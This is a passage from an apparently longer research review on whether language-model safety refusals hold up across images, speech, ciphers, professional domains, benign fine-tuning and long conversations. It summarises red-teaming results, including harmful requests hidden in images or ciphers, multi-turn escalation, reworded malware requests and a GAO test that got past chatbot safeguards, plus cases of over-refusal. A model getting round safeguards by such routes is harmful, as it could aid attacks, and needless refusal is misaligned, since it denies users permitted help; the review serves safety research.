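| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed a test with single images and failed one with several. GPT-4o mini was safer with images than without.

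Broomfield and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite its image inputs as plain English and checked whether it would refuse the rewritten requests. For the two kinds of image that had been most effective against it, this lowered the unsafe rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 13% to 17%. GPT-4o could therefore read the images and usually refuse the unsafe requests in them, but it often refused only after the requests were rewritten in plain English.

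Newer models have smaller gaps, at least among those with openly available weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten of them on 472 harmful requests. On average, the models refused 92.6% of the requests when they were typed with no image, and 87.5% when an image contained the harmful text and the typed part was a neutral question about it. Eight of the ten refused less often with the image, but only three by more than five percentage points. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the largest drop, from 79.2% to 61.7%.

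With the same neutral question, all ten models refused less often when a photograph or drawing showed a harmful activity than when the image spelled out the request in text. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the time for pictures and 89.2% for written text. A picture is more ambiguous than a sentence, so some of these answers may be reasonable. The models also refused unrelated harmless questions more often when an accompanying image contained harmful text. Refusal rates ranged from 10.6% to 59.9% with such an image and from 0.9% to 6.1% with no image.

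Some open models still give unsafe responses much more often when a harmful request arrives as an image instead of text. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three reasoning models on 100 harmful requests in both formats, each time with added safety guidance. Unsafe responses rose from 0.0% with text to 51.5% with images for LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision and from 2.0% to 21.0% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL.

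### What a blank image does

These comparisons change two things at once, because they move the harmful text into an image and also give the model an image it didn't have before. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, isolated the second change by attaching a blank white image to typed requests that never mention an image. They used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them both with and without a reasoning mode, which made 22 "settings" in total.

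To separate a model's general readiness to refuse from its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, they borrowed two quantities from signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

*H* and *F* are the shares of harmful and harmless requests, respectively, that the model refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily overall.

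With text alone, Gemma-3-12B refused 76.9% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones, which gives a *d′* of 2.43 and a *c* of 0.48. With the blank image, it refused 92.5% and 15.6%. Its *d′* barely changed, at 2.45, but *c* fell to −0.21, so the image made the model more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The threshold *c* clearly moved in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. Qwen3-VL-2B went from refusing 40.0% of the harmless requests to refusing 74.1%, while a version of LLaVA-1.5 went from refusing 61.8% of the harmful ones to refusing 29.3%. Ordinary photographs shifted the threshold about as much as the blank image did in most models. Adding neutral text of the same length usually had a much smaller effect or moved the threshold in the opposite direction.

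Zhang and colleagues say their results contradict Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends primarily on the text of a request and not on the image, but the two teams' data conflict less than their conclusions do. Both tested Qwen3-VL-8B and found that adding a blank image slightly raised its refusal rate on harmful requests, from 97.0% to 98.5% in one study and from 96.9% to 98.5% in the other. When Zhang and colleagues attached the blank image to harmless requests that sound risky, refusals rose from 50.3% to 77.6%. The harmless requests in Li and colleagues' test were unrelated everyday ones. A model that already refuses nearly every blatantly harmful request can't refuse many more, so the effect of an image is easiest to see on borderline requests.

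The finding also makes the gaps reported for text inside images harder to interpret. A blank image lowered MiMo-VL-7B-RL's refusal rate on harmful requests by 24 points with reasoning off and by 20 with it on. The model's 19-point gap in *Safe in Its Own Words* could therefore come largely from the presence of an image. This is only a suspicion, because the two studies used different requests. Testing the typed requests with a blank image beside them would have settled the question.

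The form of the answer can matter as much as the form of the request. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests about images and asked them to reply either in words or by marking a location in the picture. On three test sets, the average refusal rate ranged from 43.8% to 75.9% for replies in words and from 12.7% to 19.4% for marks. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most careful model, refused less often when marking, by 19.5 percentage points on one set and 46.4 on another. Perhaps the models had seen few examples of refusals in a format made for coordinates.

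### Speech

Modern voice assistants can process sound directly instead of first converting it to text. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that do this refuse spoken requests as often as written ones. Its set of plainly harmful requests has 8,708 items in English and Chinese. The English results for five models were as follows.

| Refusal rate | Text | Clear speech | Varied voices and backgrounds |
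|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% |

Refusal barely weakened here, and the Gemini models refused more when they heard the request. *RedVox*, which used recordings of real people in five languages, seems to have found the opposite. In its regression, the odds of an unsafe or borderline answer were 0.38 times as high for text-only requests as for spoken ones. If a model gave such answers to 20% of spoken requests, that ratio would imply about 9% for text.

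The studies mostly agree on the models they have in common. In *RedVox*, the Gemini models showed no significant increase with audio, and Qwen3-Omni was the only open model that largely avoided one. The big increases came from Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal, which Wang and colleagues did not test. Synthetic voices are a less likely explanation for the disagreement. *VoxSafeBench* used them for most of its audio, but when Wang and colleagues repeated some of their other tests with human recordings, no average changed by more than 3.2 points.

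*RedVox* also includes an audio version of the blank-image test. Models received participants' requests either as text alone or as the same text with silence or background noise. Adding the irrelevant audio raised the share of unsafe or borderline answers in most of the open models, by up to 20 percentage points for Voxtral. As with images, adding audio can make a model less safe, whatever the audio contains.

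Older open models showed a clearer gap between text and speech. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found that Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 0.96% of written requests and 6.92% of the same requests in a neutral voice. The figures for Typhoon-audio were 56.35% and 84.23%. Both models refused somewhat more often when the speaker sounded angry, sad or happy. The gap can depend on what is measured, though. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) graded how toxic the answers were and found that Qwen2 did slightly worse with text and Phi-4 slightly worse with audio.

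Behaving safely in conversation includes protecting private information as well as refusing harmful requests. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, reformat or save confidential details such as account numbers and passwords. Gemini-3-Pro disclosed them 23.9% of the time in text and 77.7% in clear speech, even though it refused harmful requests more often in speech.

A speaker's voice can also change what the right answer is. A child may ask how to use a power drill in the same words as an adult, but the assistant should suggest that the child find a grown-up. Structural safety generalisation does not help here, because the same text calls for different answers. GPT-4o-Audio gave direct answers to every such request in a child's voice. Gemini-3-Pro acknowledged the child and adapted its answer in 39.5% of cases. Text models given the same words and a note that the speaker was a child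 adapted in 92.5% of cases, although that figure is for the safest of three models. Human listeners recognised the children's voices 98.5% of the time, so the recordings were clear enough to identify the speakers as children.

### A model must understand a form to be unsafe in it

A model that cannot decode a message cannot give a harmful answer to it, except by accident. This *competence condition* applies to unusual forms just as it does to low-resource languages. Ignoring accidents, the unsafe response rate is a product:

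$$U = C \times V$$

*C* is the share of requests that the model understands, and *V* is the share of those that it answers harmfully. If an older model understands 10% of the requests in some encoding and answers 60% of those harmfully, its unsafe response rate is 6%. A newer model that understands 95% and answers 20% of those harmfully has a rate of 19%. The newer model looks about three times as dangerous, even though it is much less likely to answer harmfully when it understands a request.

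*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested models by having them write their answers in a simple cipher. Across all requests, the cipher made no notable difference to safety, but this was because poor comprehension hid its effect. Among requests that the models understood, harmful answers were almost twice as common with the cipher as without.

Models have since become better at reading ciphers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that models of that time often grasped the gist of an enciphered text but could not decipher it exactly. According to *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced gibberish in an unfamiliar cipher, while Gemini 3 and recent GPT-5 models could communicate in it, which opened a gap in their safeguards. *Jailbroken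 Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that more capable Claude models lose less of their ability when working in complex ciphers, so their answers are also becoming more useful. Developers therefore cannot assume that a format that was harmless with last year's model is still harmless.

Images of text in low-resource languages fit the same pattern, though the evidence is imperfect. Broomfield and colleagues found unsafe response rates of 8.58% for images of Welsh and Tamil text and 22.35% for images of English text. The models properly understood only 2.83% of the Welsh and Tamil images, compared with 44.82% of typed text in the same languages. Since the unsafe response rate exceeds the share of images understood, the grader probably counted some answers to misread requests as harmful.

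If differences in comprehension fully explained the gaps between forms, those gaps would disappear once researchers counted only the requests that a model had understood. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Omni-SafetyBench*. They turned 972 harmful requests into 24 forms using text, images, video and audio, and asked each of 11 models to describe what it had received. They then calculated the unsafe response rate only for inputs that the model had described correctly. This rate is *V* in the formula above.

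| Unsafe response rate among understood inputs | One medium | Sound, pictures and text together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.4% | 33.5% |

The rate was higher for the combined media in all 11 models, so comprehension alone doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because, with misunderstood inputs left out, the two columns no longer cover exactly the same requests. A model may also describe a picture correctly without working out what the user wants to do with it.

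Stronger models also do not always have larger gaps. Gemini 3 Pro has a much larger gap than its predecessor, but Gemini 3 Flash has a smaller one than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL and found smaller gaps in larger models. When harmful text was presented in an image instead of typed, the refusal rate fell by 13.3 points in the smallest model, 1.9 in the middle one and 0.2 in the largest. The smallest model still refused 72.3% of the images, so it could evidently read many of them.

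A model must therefore be able to understand a format before a safety gap can appear in it, but that ability doesn't determine how large the gap will be. The risk may be greatest when a model has just learned to read a format and its safety behaviour has not caught up, which would explain both the new cipher failures and the shrinking gap for text in images. However, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Curse* that when a model treats speech and text more alike, weaknesses in its text safeguards can carry over to speech.

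## Does safety hold across subject areas?

Models that are safer on one kind of harm tend to be safer on others, but a model that refuses general harmful requests may still answer harmful questions about medicine, law or finance, or write harmful software. Researchers can't compare strictly matched requests across subjects, as they can when they translate a request or put it in an image, because changing the subject also changes what the user wants. They instead check whether the models that are safest on one subject are also safest on others, or compare a model before and after training on a particular subject.

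### One factor or many?

In their study of ten languages, Zhang and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many correlated measurements with a few hidden quantities. Psychologists developed it to study why pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others. If models that respond safely to requests about weapons usually also respond safely to requests about fraud, a sort of general safety factor can account for both.

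The method expresses the strength of each factor as a number called an eigenvalue. Take the simplest case, with only two types of harm. If models' scores on the two have a positive correlation *r*, the eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_1 = 1 + r, \qquad \lambda_2 = 1 - r$$

With no correlation, both equal 1 and neither factor dominates. A correlation of 0.5 gives 1.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 3, and a correlation of 0.8 gives 1.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 9. Zhang and colleagues analysed hundreds of requests at once, so their ratios don't convert into a single correlation, but a higher ratio still means one factor dominates more.

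The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second on MultiJail but only 3.31 times the second on XSafety. Zhang and colleagues required a ratio of at least 3 to treat safety as a single quantity, and they call the XSafety result borderline. A second check on MultiJail also supported a single factor. Once their formula had accounted for each model's overall robustness and each request's difficulty, the remaining variation was hardly more correlated between requests about the same type of harm (0.027) than between requests about different types (0.004). There was little sign that some models are specifically good at refusing one type of harmful request, such as requests about drugs.

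Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, not through a separate "safety circuit" for each topic. Factor analysis cannot establish this, because it compares models with one another and does not examine how any of them works internally. A developer that collects many training examples about weapons probably also collects many about fraud, and its models would then do well on both even if they learned the two separately. The sample is also narrow, with 61 configurations from 16 models and five companies, and the non-reasoning Grok models were so much less safe than the rest that they may account for part of the factor's dominance.

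Models can refuse some kinds of harm more often than others even when there is a dominant factor, because correlations don't depend on averages. If every model were 30 points worse on weapons than on fraud, the correlation between the two would be unchanged. On MultiJail, the average share of safe responses ranged from 86.5% for child abuse to 97.8% for attempts to obtain personal information, with weapons at 89.0% and self-harm at 94.6%. The categories contain different requests, some more ambiguous than others, so these gaps may reflect the requests rather than the subjects. The ranking of categories by difficulty was only moderately consistent across configurations (0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1).

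The remaining differences between languages seem to be concentrated in physical harms. Zhang and colleagues examined the 100 largest prompt-specific gaps (the extra difficulty of one request in one language) and found that the average was highest for theft, at 4.02, compared with 2.70 for weapons and 2.17 for discrimination. They suggest that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones.

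The evidence for theft is weak, however. At least eight of the 18 theft entries are the same request, about hot-wiring a car, in different languages. Without those eight, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below the figure for discrimination. The weapons result does not depend on that request. But on XSafety the largest average gaps were for "unsafe instruction" and "goal hijacking" (attempts to divert a model from its task), and neither category is defined by physical harm.

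### Medicine, law and finance

General safety tests mostly cover crimes that anyone would recognise, such as making a bomb. Breaches of professional ethics can be harder to spot. For example, a doctor may have to withhold a patient's records from a relative who has a sympathetic reason for wanting them, and a language model used as a medical assistant should do the same.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind in Japanese, based on 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Five language models wrote questions that would violate the guidelines, and the researchers kept the 1,935 that at least two of five other models refused. Another automated process turned these into conversations that approach the harmful request gradually. The final test has 2,345 three-turn conversations. Two judge models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

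Across 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Part of this fall comes from the test's design, because the conversations start with milder questions and become more harmful. A model can score 10 on the first turn just by answering an innocent question well. The scores therefore don't show how much of the fall was due to the length of the conversation. Measuring that would have required giving the same models the final request on its own.

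The differences between models are more informative because all of them faced the same user messages. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9. Three models specialised in medicine fell below 4 by the third turn. Two of these, the II-Medical models, are fine-tuned versions of general Qwen3 models. The smaller one averaged 4.50, compared with 5.60 for its original Qwen3 model, and the larger one averaged 4.85, compared with 6.40. Medical training therefore seems to have made both models less safe on medical questions.

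Liu and colleagues also tested six medical models in English, and all six did worse than in Japanese, so the Japanese language does not explain their low scores. A conversation passed if no answer scored 2 or lower. The models passed between 8% and 16% of conversations in English, compared with 14% to 36% in Japanese. The researchers did not test general models in English, so we can't tell whether only medical models do worse in English. Scores did not differ significantly between the eight groups of ethical principles, which fits the idea that a model has a general level of safety, at least within medicine.

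A model can also pass a general safety test and fail one in its own speciality. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five specialised versions of two older models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, before applying their repair method. They used 100 general harmful requests and separate sets about medicine, law and finance.

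| Unsafe response rate | General requests | Requests in its own subject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-2, law | 0% | 17.0% |
| Llama-2, finance | 0% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21% | 71.8% |

A tester using only the general requests would have found nothing wrong with the three Llama models. It is less clear that specialisation caused the failures, because the comparison leaves out the original models' results on the professional questions. The original models may never have refused such questions reliably. The professional requests may also be less blatantly harmful than the general ones, which come from the widely used AdvBench set.

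Professional assistants may have access to records and tools, and *Mind the GAP* (2026) found cases where a model refused in words but still made a forbidden tool call.

### How harmless training data weaken refusal

A company that wants a legal or medical assistant usually fine-tunes a general chat model on examples from its field. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the examples are all harmless. In an ordinary professional dataset every answer is helpful, so nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse.

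Earlier research suggests that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answers, and that light fine-tuning on instructions also teaches mostly how to begin a response. A few hundred examples that go straight into a helpful answer may therefore be enough to override the habit of opening with a refusal.

The best controlled evidence comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned seven chat models on five harmless datasets, using the same settings and 1,600 examples each time. They ran each combination with three random seeds, giving 21 fine-tuned models per dataset. They counted refusal as weakened if the unsafe response rate on 288 harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

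| Training data | Models with weakened refusal | Median rise in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Programming instructions (Code-Alpaca) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3 of 21 | a few points at most |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0 of 21 | a few points at most |

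Before further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 0.7% of the requests. The rate rose to between 34% and 59% after training on any of the three instruction datasets, but stayed below 1.5% after training on mathematics or medical exams. The form of the data seems to matter more than the subject. Instruction datasets consist of varied requests to list, explain or write something, and most harmful requests have the same form. A model that learns to comply with every request of this form may therefore comply with harmful ones too. Mathematics problems and exam questions look different, so learning to answer them affects safety less.

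Cao and colleagues fine-tuned another model and also tried a method that adjusts all of a model's parameters, bringing the total to 138 fine-tuned models. This method, which they used only with the instruction datasets, raised unsafe response rates to between 41% and 84%. Runs that differed only in their random seed had unsafe response rates up to 26 percentage points apart, so a company cannot assume that a second training run will be as safe as the first.

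The division between kinds of data does not hold reliably. All three exceptions for mathematics came from one model, OLMo-2-13B, whose unsafe response rate rose by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same mathematics dataset substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although the Llama model kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiment. Differences in training settings or safety tests may explain the disagreement.

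Differences in training data and testing may explain why training on medical exam questions did no harm while the II-Medical models did poorly. The 1,600 exam questions are probably a small and uniform dataset compared with what the developers of a medical model use. Cao and colleagues also tested with single, plainly harmful requests, while Liu and colleagues used conversations designed to gradually overcome a model's refusals, which could expose a weakness that plain requests don't.

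### Requests for harmful software

Programming is a special case because a model's answer can be a working tool, such as a keylogger, which secretly records what someone types. A programming assistant should therefore be at least as careful as a chat assistant, but models from 2024 and 2025 often complied with requests for harmful software.

According to the review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, the 11 models tested on the RMCBench benchmark in 2024 refused an average of 28.7% of requests for malicious code. They refused 40.4% when the request was in words, but 11.5% when they had to work from existing code, for example by completing or translating it. On MalwareBench, published in 2025, 29 models refused an average of 60.9% of plain requests and 39.9% after the researchers reworded them to get past safeguards.

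Refusal rates vary widely around these averages, both between models and between wordings. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), the paper that introduced MalwareBench, reports that OpenAI's o1-preview refused 77.3% of the reworded requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61.3%. Claude's refusal rate ranged from 18% to 96% depending on the kind of rewording. A model's score on such a benchmark therefore depends heavily on which rewordings the researchers chose.

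The same companies' models refused nearly all of the direct requests in AdvBench, most of which ask for text rather than code. That contrast suggests that models refuse requests for harmful code less reliably than requests for harmful text, but the benchmarks also differ in subject, wording and the models tested. Many of the benchmarks mix requests for working code with requests for information, so a single refusal rate can't show whether a model would write a virus or only explain one.

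Young and Moody's *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) used five judge models to sort 3,133 prompts from four benchmarks into requests for code and requests for knowledge. The final collection has 1,554 code prompts and 388 knowledge prompts. A larger version, *Code as a Weapon* (2026), replaced four of the five judges, and the new panel gave the same label to 94% of the original prompts. The distinction is therefore clear enough for different models to apply consistently.

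The collection does not include the same request as both a code prompt and a knowledge prompt. All 388 knowledge prompts come from AdvBench, which also covers fraud, weapons and disinformation. Young and Moody prepared them for an unpublished comparison, which found that 13 programming models refused requests for code less often than "matched" requests for information. The prompts were therefore probably matched by source, not content. If so, some of the gap could reflect the subject of the request instead of the form of the answer. A cleaner test would ask each model both to explain and to write the same piece of malware.

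It is also unclear whether models built for programming are more or less careful than general ones. Young and Moody argue in *Code as a Weapon* that existing benchmarks cannot settle this. In a small comparison on MalwareBench between two models from the same company, the programming model Qwen-Coder-Turbo refused 58.8% of the reworded requests and the general model Qwen-Max refused 63.2%.

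## Does safe behaviour last through a long conversation?

In most tests, models give riskier answers over the course of a conversation than to a single request. The size of the change differs greatly between models, and part of the measured change comes from how researchers score conversations. Some models instead refuse more and help less as the conversation goes on.

### What a conversation adds

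A user can split a harmful task across several messages that each look harmless. Someone might ask for a warm letter from a grandson to his grandmother, then for a line about a lost phone, then for a line asking her to send money to a new account. Together, these requests produce a scam, and a model that evaluates each message separately would miss it.

A run of helpful answers can also make another helpful answer more likely, because the model predicts each answer from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers.

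The user can also supply new context. A model might refuse to explain how to open a lock without a key, then help once the user says they are training as a locksmith. The model may be right to change its response, because the explanation has changed what the request means.

Apart from these three differences, a longer conversation gives a model more chances to produce a harmful response. If each response had a 10% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, then 34% of four-response conversations (1 − 0.9⁴) would contain at least one harmful response, even though the chance per response stayed the same throughout.

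### When the user explains

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, isolated the effect of new context by simulating conversations with and without it. They gave a harmless purpose to each of 398 requests that sound harmful. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media for a marketing course. A language model played the user. In some conversations it made the purpose clear at least once, and in others it only objected, rephrased the request or said things like "I see". The 14 models tested gave an average of four responses per conversation, so even these conversations were fairly short.

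A judge model scored every response from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful), and scores of 4 or more counted as harmful. Each conversation received the score of its worst response. For comparison, the models also answered the same requests with the harmless purpose stated at once, in a single prompt. The table gives the average scores for five of the models.

| Harmfulness (1 to 5) | First response | Purpose stated at once | Conversation without explanation | Conversation with explanation |
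|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Across all 14 models, the score rose by an average of about 0.65 points in conversations without an explanation and 1.46 points in those with one. The new context in the explanation therefore accounts for a little over half of the 1.46-point rise. The rest must have other causes, such as repeated asking or the extra chances for a model to respond unsafely.

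Longer conversations give a model more chances to respond harmfully, but this alone cannot explain the largest increases. Qwen3-Next-80B gave a harmful first response to 9.4% of requests, and 65.0% of its conversations with an explanation contained at least one harmful response. If each later response had independently had the same 9.4% chance of being harmful, the figure would have been about a third. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share rose only from 7.9% to 12.2%, well below the roughly 28% that the same calculation gives.

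The explanations also made the models far more useful. Zheng and colleagues listed harmless information that would serve each user's purpose. First responses covered 10.5% to 37.6% of it, depending on the model, while conversations with an explanation covered 37.0% to 75.2%. Coverage rose much less without an explanation. Objecting to a refusal made the next response less useful than average and no safer.

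The risk also depended on how users made their purpose clear. Responses were 0.32 points more harmful than the model's average when users only explained their purpose, and 0.84 points more harmful when they asked the question again with the purpose included. Usefulness rose by about the same amount in both cases.

It is unclear how many of the high-scoring responses were mistakes. Every simulated user had a harmless purpose, so a detailed answer was often what the user needed. The judge model's instructions had space for only one user message and the response, so it may have penalised answers that the user's explanation elsewhere in the conversation justified. However, a model cannot check whether an explanation is true, and a dishonest user could give the same one.

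### Does a firm first refusal help?

Zheng and colleagues also examined whether a firm refusal at the start protects the rest of the conversation. They sorted conversations into three groups by how much of the checklist the first response covered. In the first group, which they call hard refusals, it covered none. In the second, it covered up to half as much as the model's answer did when the user stated the purpose at once, and in the third, more than half. When the user went on to explain, all three groups ended with similar average harmfulness, between 3.0 and 3.3. They conclude that a hard refusal gives no lasting safety advantage.

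Yet they also found that the safety of the first response predicts the safety of the whole conversation. Their regression estimates a conversation's harmfulness as

$$\hat{S} = 1.30 + 0.56\,S_1 + 0.35\,B + 0.08\,T$$

where *S*₁ is the harmfulness of the first response, *B* is the number of messages that make the harmless purpose clearer, and *T* is the number of turns. (The full version also adjusts for each model's general level.) Take a conversation with six turns and two such messages. If the first response scores 1, the formula predicts a final score of 3.0, and if it scores 2, the prediction is 3.6.

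Both findings can be true because the three groups are based on how useful the first response was, while *S*₁ measures how harmful it was. A flat refusal and a careful, partly helpful answer can both score close to 1 for harmfulness, so the groups may have started close together on that scale. If they started half a point apart, the formula would predict a difference of only 0.28 points at the end, which is about the spread the study found.

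The coefficient of 0.56 also implies partial convergence, since any initial difference in harmfulness shrinks by almost half. Some of the link between the first response and the final score is automatic, because the final score is that of the worst response, including the first. A conversation whose first response scores 4 therefore cannot have a final score below 4.

A harmful first answer suggests that the model will also behave unsafely later in the conversation, but even an outright refusal is only weak evidence that it will stay safe. Many safety tests stop after one response, so they would give a perfect score to a model that refuses at first and gives a harmful answer three messages later.

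### Conversations about images

The rise can be steeper when the conversation is designed to wear down a model's refusals. In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 17 vision-language models. They paired 2,000 harmful requests with images and turned each request into four conversations of two, four, six and eight turns. All 17 models gave unsafe responses more often at the end of an eight-turn conversation than after a single prompt. The increase ranged from 13 percentage points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which was already unsafe 41% of the time, to 39 points for Gemma-3-4B.

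| Unsafe response rate | Single prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 36% | 47% | 49% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 32% | 34% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 11% | 19% | 30% | 35% | 42% |
| InternVL3-78B | 13% | 22% | 39% | 38% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18% | 42% | 49% | 51% | 57% |

Much of the increase came early. GPT-4o's rate rose by 20 points between the single prompt and the two-turn conversation, but by only four points between four turns and eight. The rise would be more even if it came only from models becoming less careful as a conversation went on. The conversations used four known methods for getting around refusals, which probably explain some of the early jump. Comparing two turns with eight is fairer, and the rate still rose in every model, by 8 to 23 points.

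GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the conversations in advance, and Zhu and colleagues edited out refusals. Each tested model then had to continue a conversation in which the assistant had always cooperated. If it had written the earlier answers itself, a careful model might have refused at the second turn and never reached the later ones. The figures therefore show how models behave after an assistant has cooperated, and they may overstate how often real conversations would end in an unsafe response.

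Zhu and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the rise. Safety training may have less effect as a conversation proceeds, users may split a harmful request into parts that look harmless, and earlier cooperative answers may encourage further cooperation. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the longer conversations changed all three factors at once. A test of the effect of earlier answers would need to keep the user's messages fixed and vary only the assistant's replies. A test of the effect of splitting would need to compare a request divided over several turns with the same request made in a single turn after an equally long, unrelated conversation.

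Some other evidence suggests that earlier answers matter. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2024 Anthropic study in which harmful responses increased rapidly once the number of example exchanges in a prompt passed a threshold. But those examples were harmful questions with compliant answers, so the result may not apply to a conversation that has been harmless so far. In *SafeMT*, models were also more likely to give a harmful response after describing a sensitive image in their own words. This is consistent with earlier answers having an effect, but a description also puts the sensitive content into text, which may make the request easier to act on.

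Factors other than length also affect whether a response is safe. Some requests got an unsafe response after two and eight turns but a safe one after four and six, even though the models were set to minimise randomness. The conversations of different lengths were also worded differently, which probably affected the outcome.

The definition of "unsafe" was also broad. In finance, medicine and law, a response counted as unsafe if it lacked a statement that it was not professional advice. The failure rate in finance was above 65% for every model. A missing disclaimer is a lapse in some settings, but it is much less serious than instructions for a crime, and the overall rates combine the two.

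### Getting worse by refusing more

A safety score can fall without an increase in harmful content. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how 13 models talk to children aged 7 to 11. One language model played a child who asked five questions in a row, and a judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities: safe content, language suited to the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and appropriate limits. Under this scheme, a refusal can contain nothing harmful and still score poorly. A child who asks about self-harm needs kindness and a suggestion to talk to a trusted adult, and a bare "I can't help with that" provides neither.

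To measure the decline, Arif and colleagues averaged the five scores for each answer and fitted a straight line across the turns. Quality fell most steeply in Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-3-8B and two Llama models, one small and one large. It stayed nearly level in stronger models, including those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The decline came mainly from more frequent generic refusals and a loss of emotional support, especially in the Llama models, rather than from a general increase in harmful content, so a test that counted only harmful answers would have missed most of it.

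Telling the models the child's age improved their answers but did not significantly change how fast the quality fell. This suggests that the answers did not get worse merely because the models failed to identify the user as a child or lost track of this.

Arif and colleagues also report the gap between each conversation's first answer and its worst later one, which averaged as much as 0.959 points. This gap exaggerates the decline, because even if quality varied at random around a constant level, the worst of four later answers would usually score below the first. The fitted line avoids this problem, but some of the later refusals may have been reactions to harder questions, since the simulated children had goals such as gradually pushing the model towards an explanation unsuitable for their age. JMedEthicBench, the Japanese medical test, has the same problem because its later questions are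 more harmful than its earlier ones.

The effect of a conversation on safety is sometimes small, and it can vary by subject. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, refusal rates for single-turn and multi-turn versions differed by only 6.3 percentage points on average, and neither version was consistently safer. In *SafeMT*, models were less likely to produce unsafe satire in a conversation than after a single prompt, but in most other subjects the conversation made their responses less safe.

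### Four covert tests of public chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan an attack, two on a bombing and two on an attack on the electrical grid. The prompts triggered every platform's safeguards, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions, but the testers got around these safeguards with common techniques. Each test took less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged it sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

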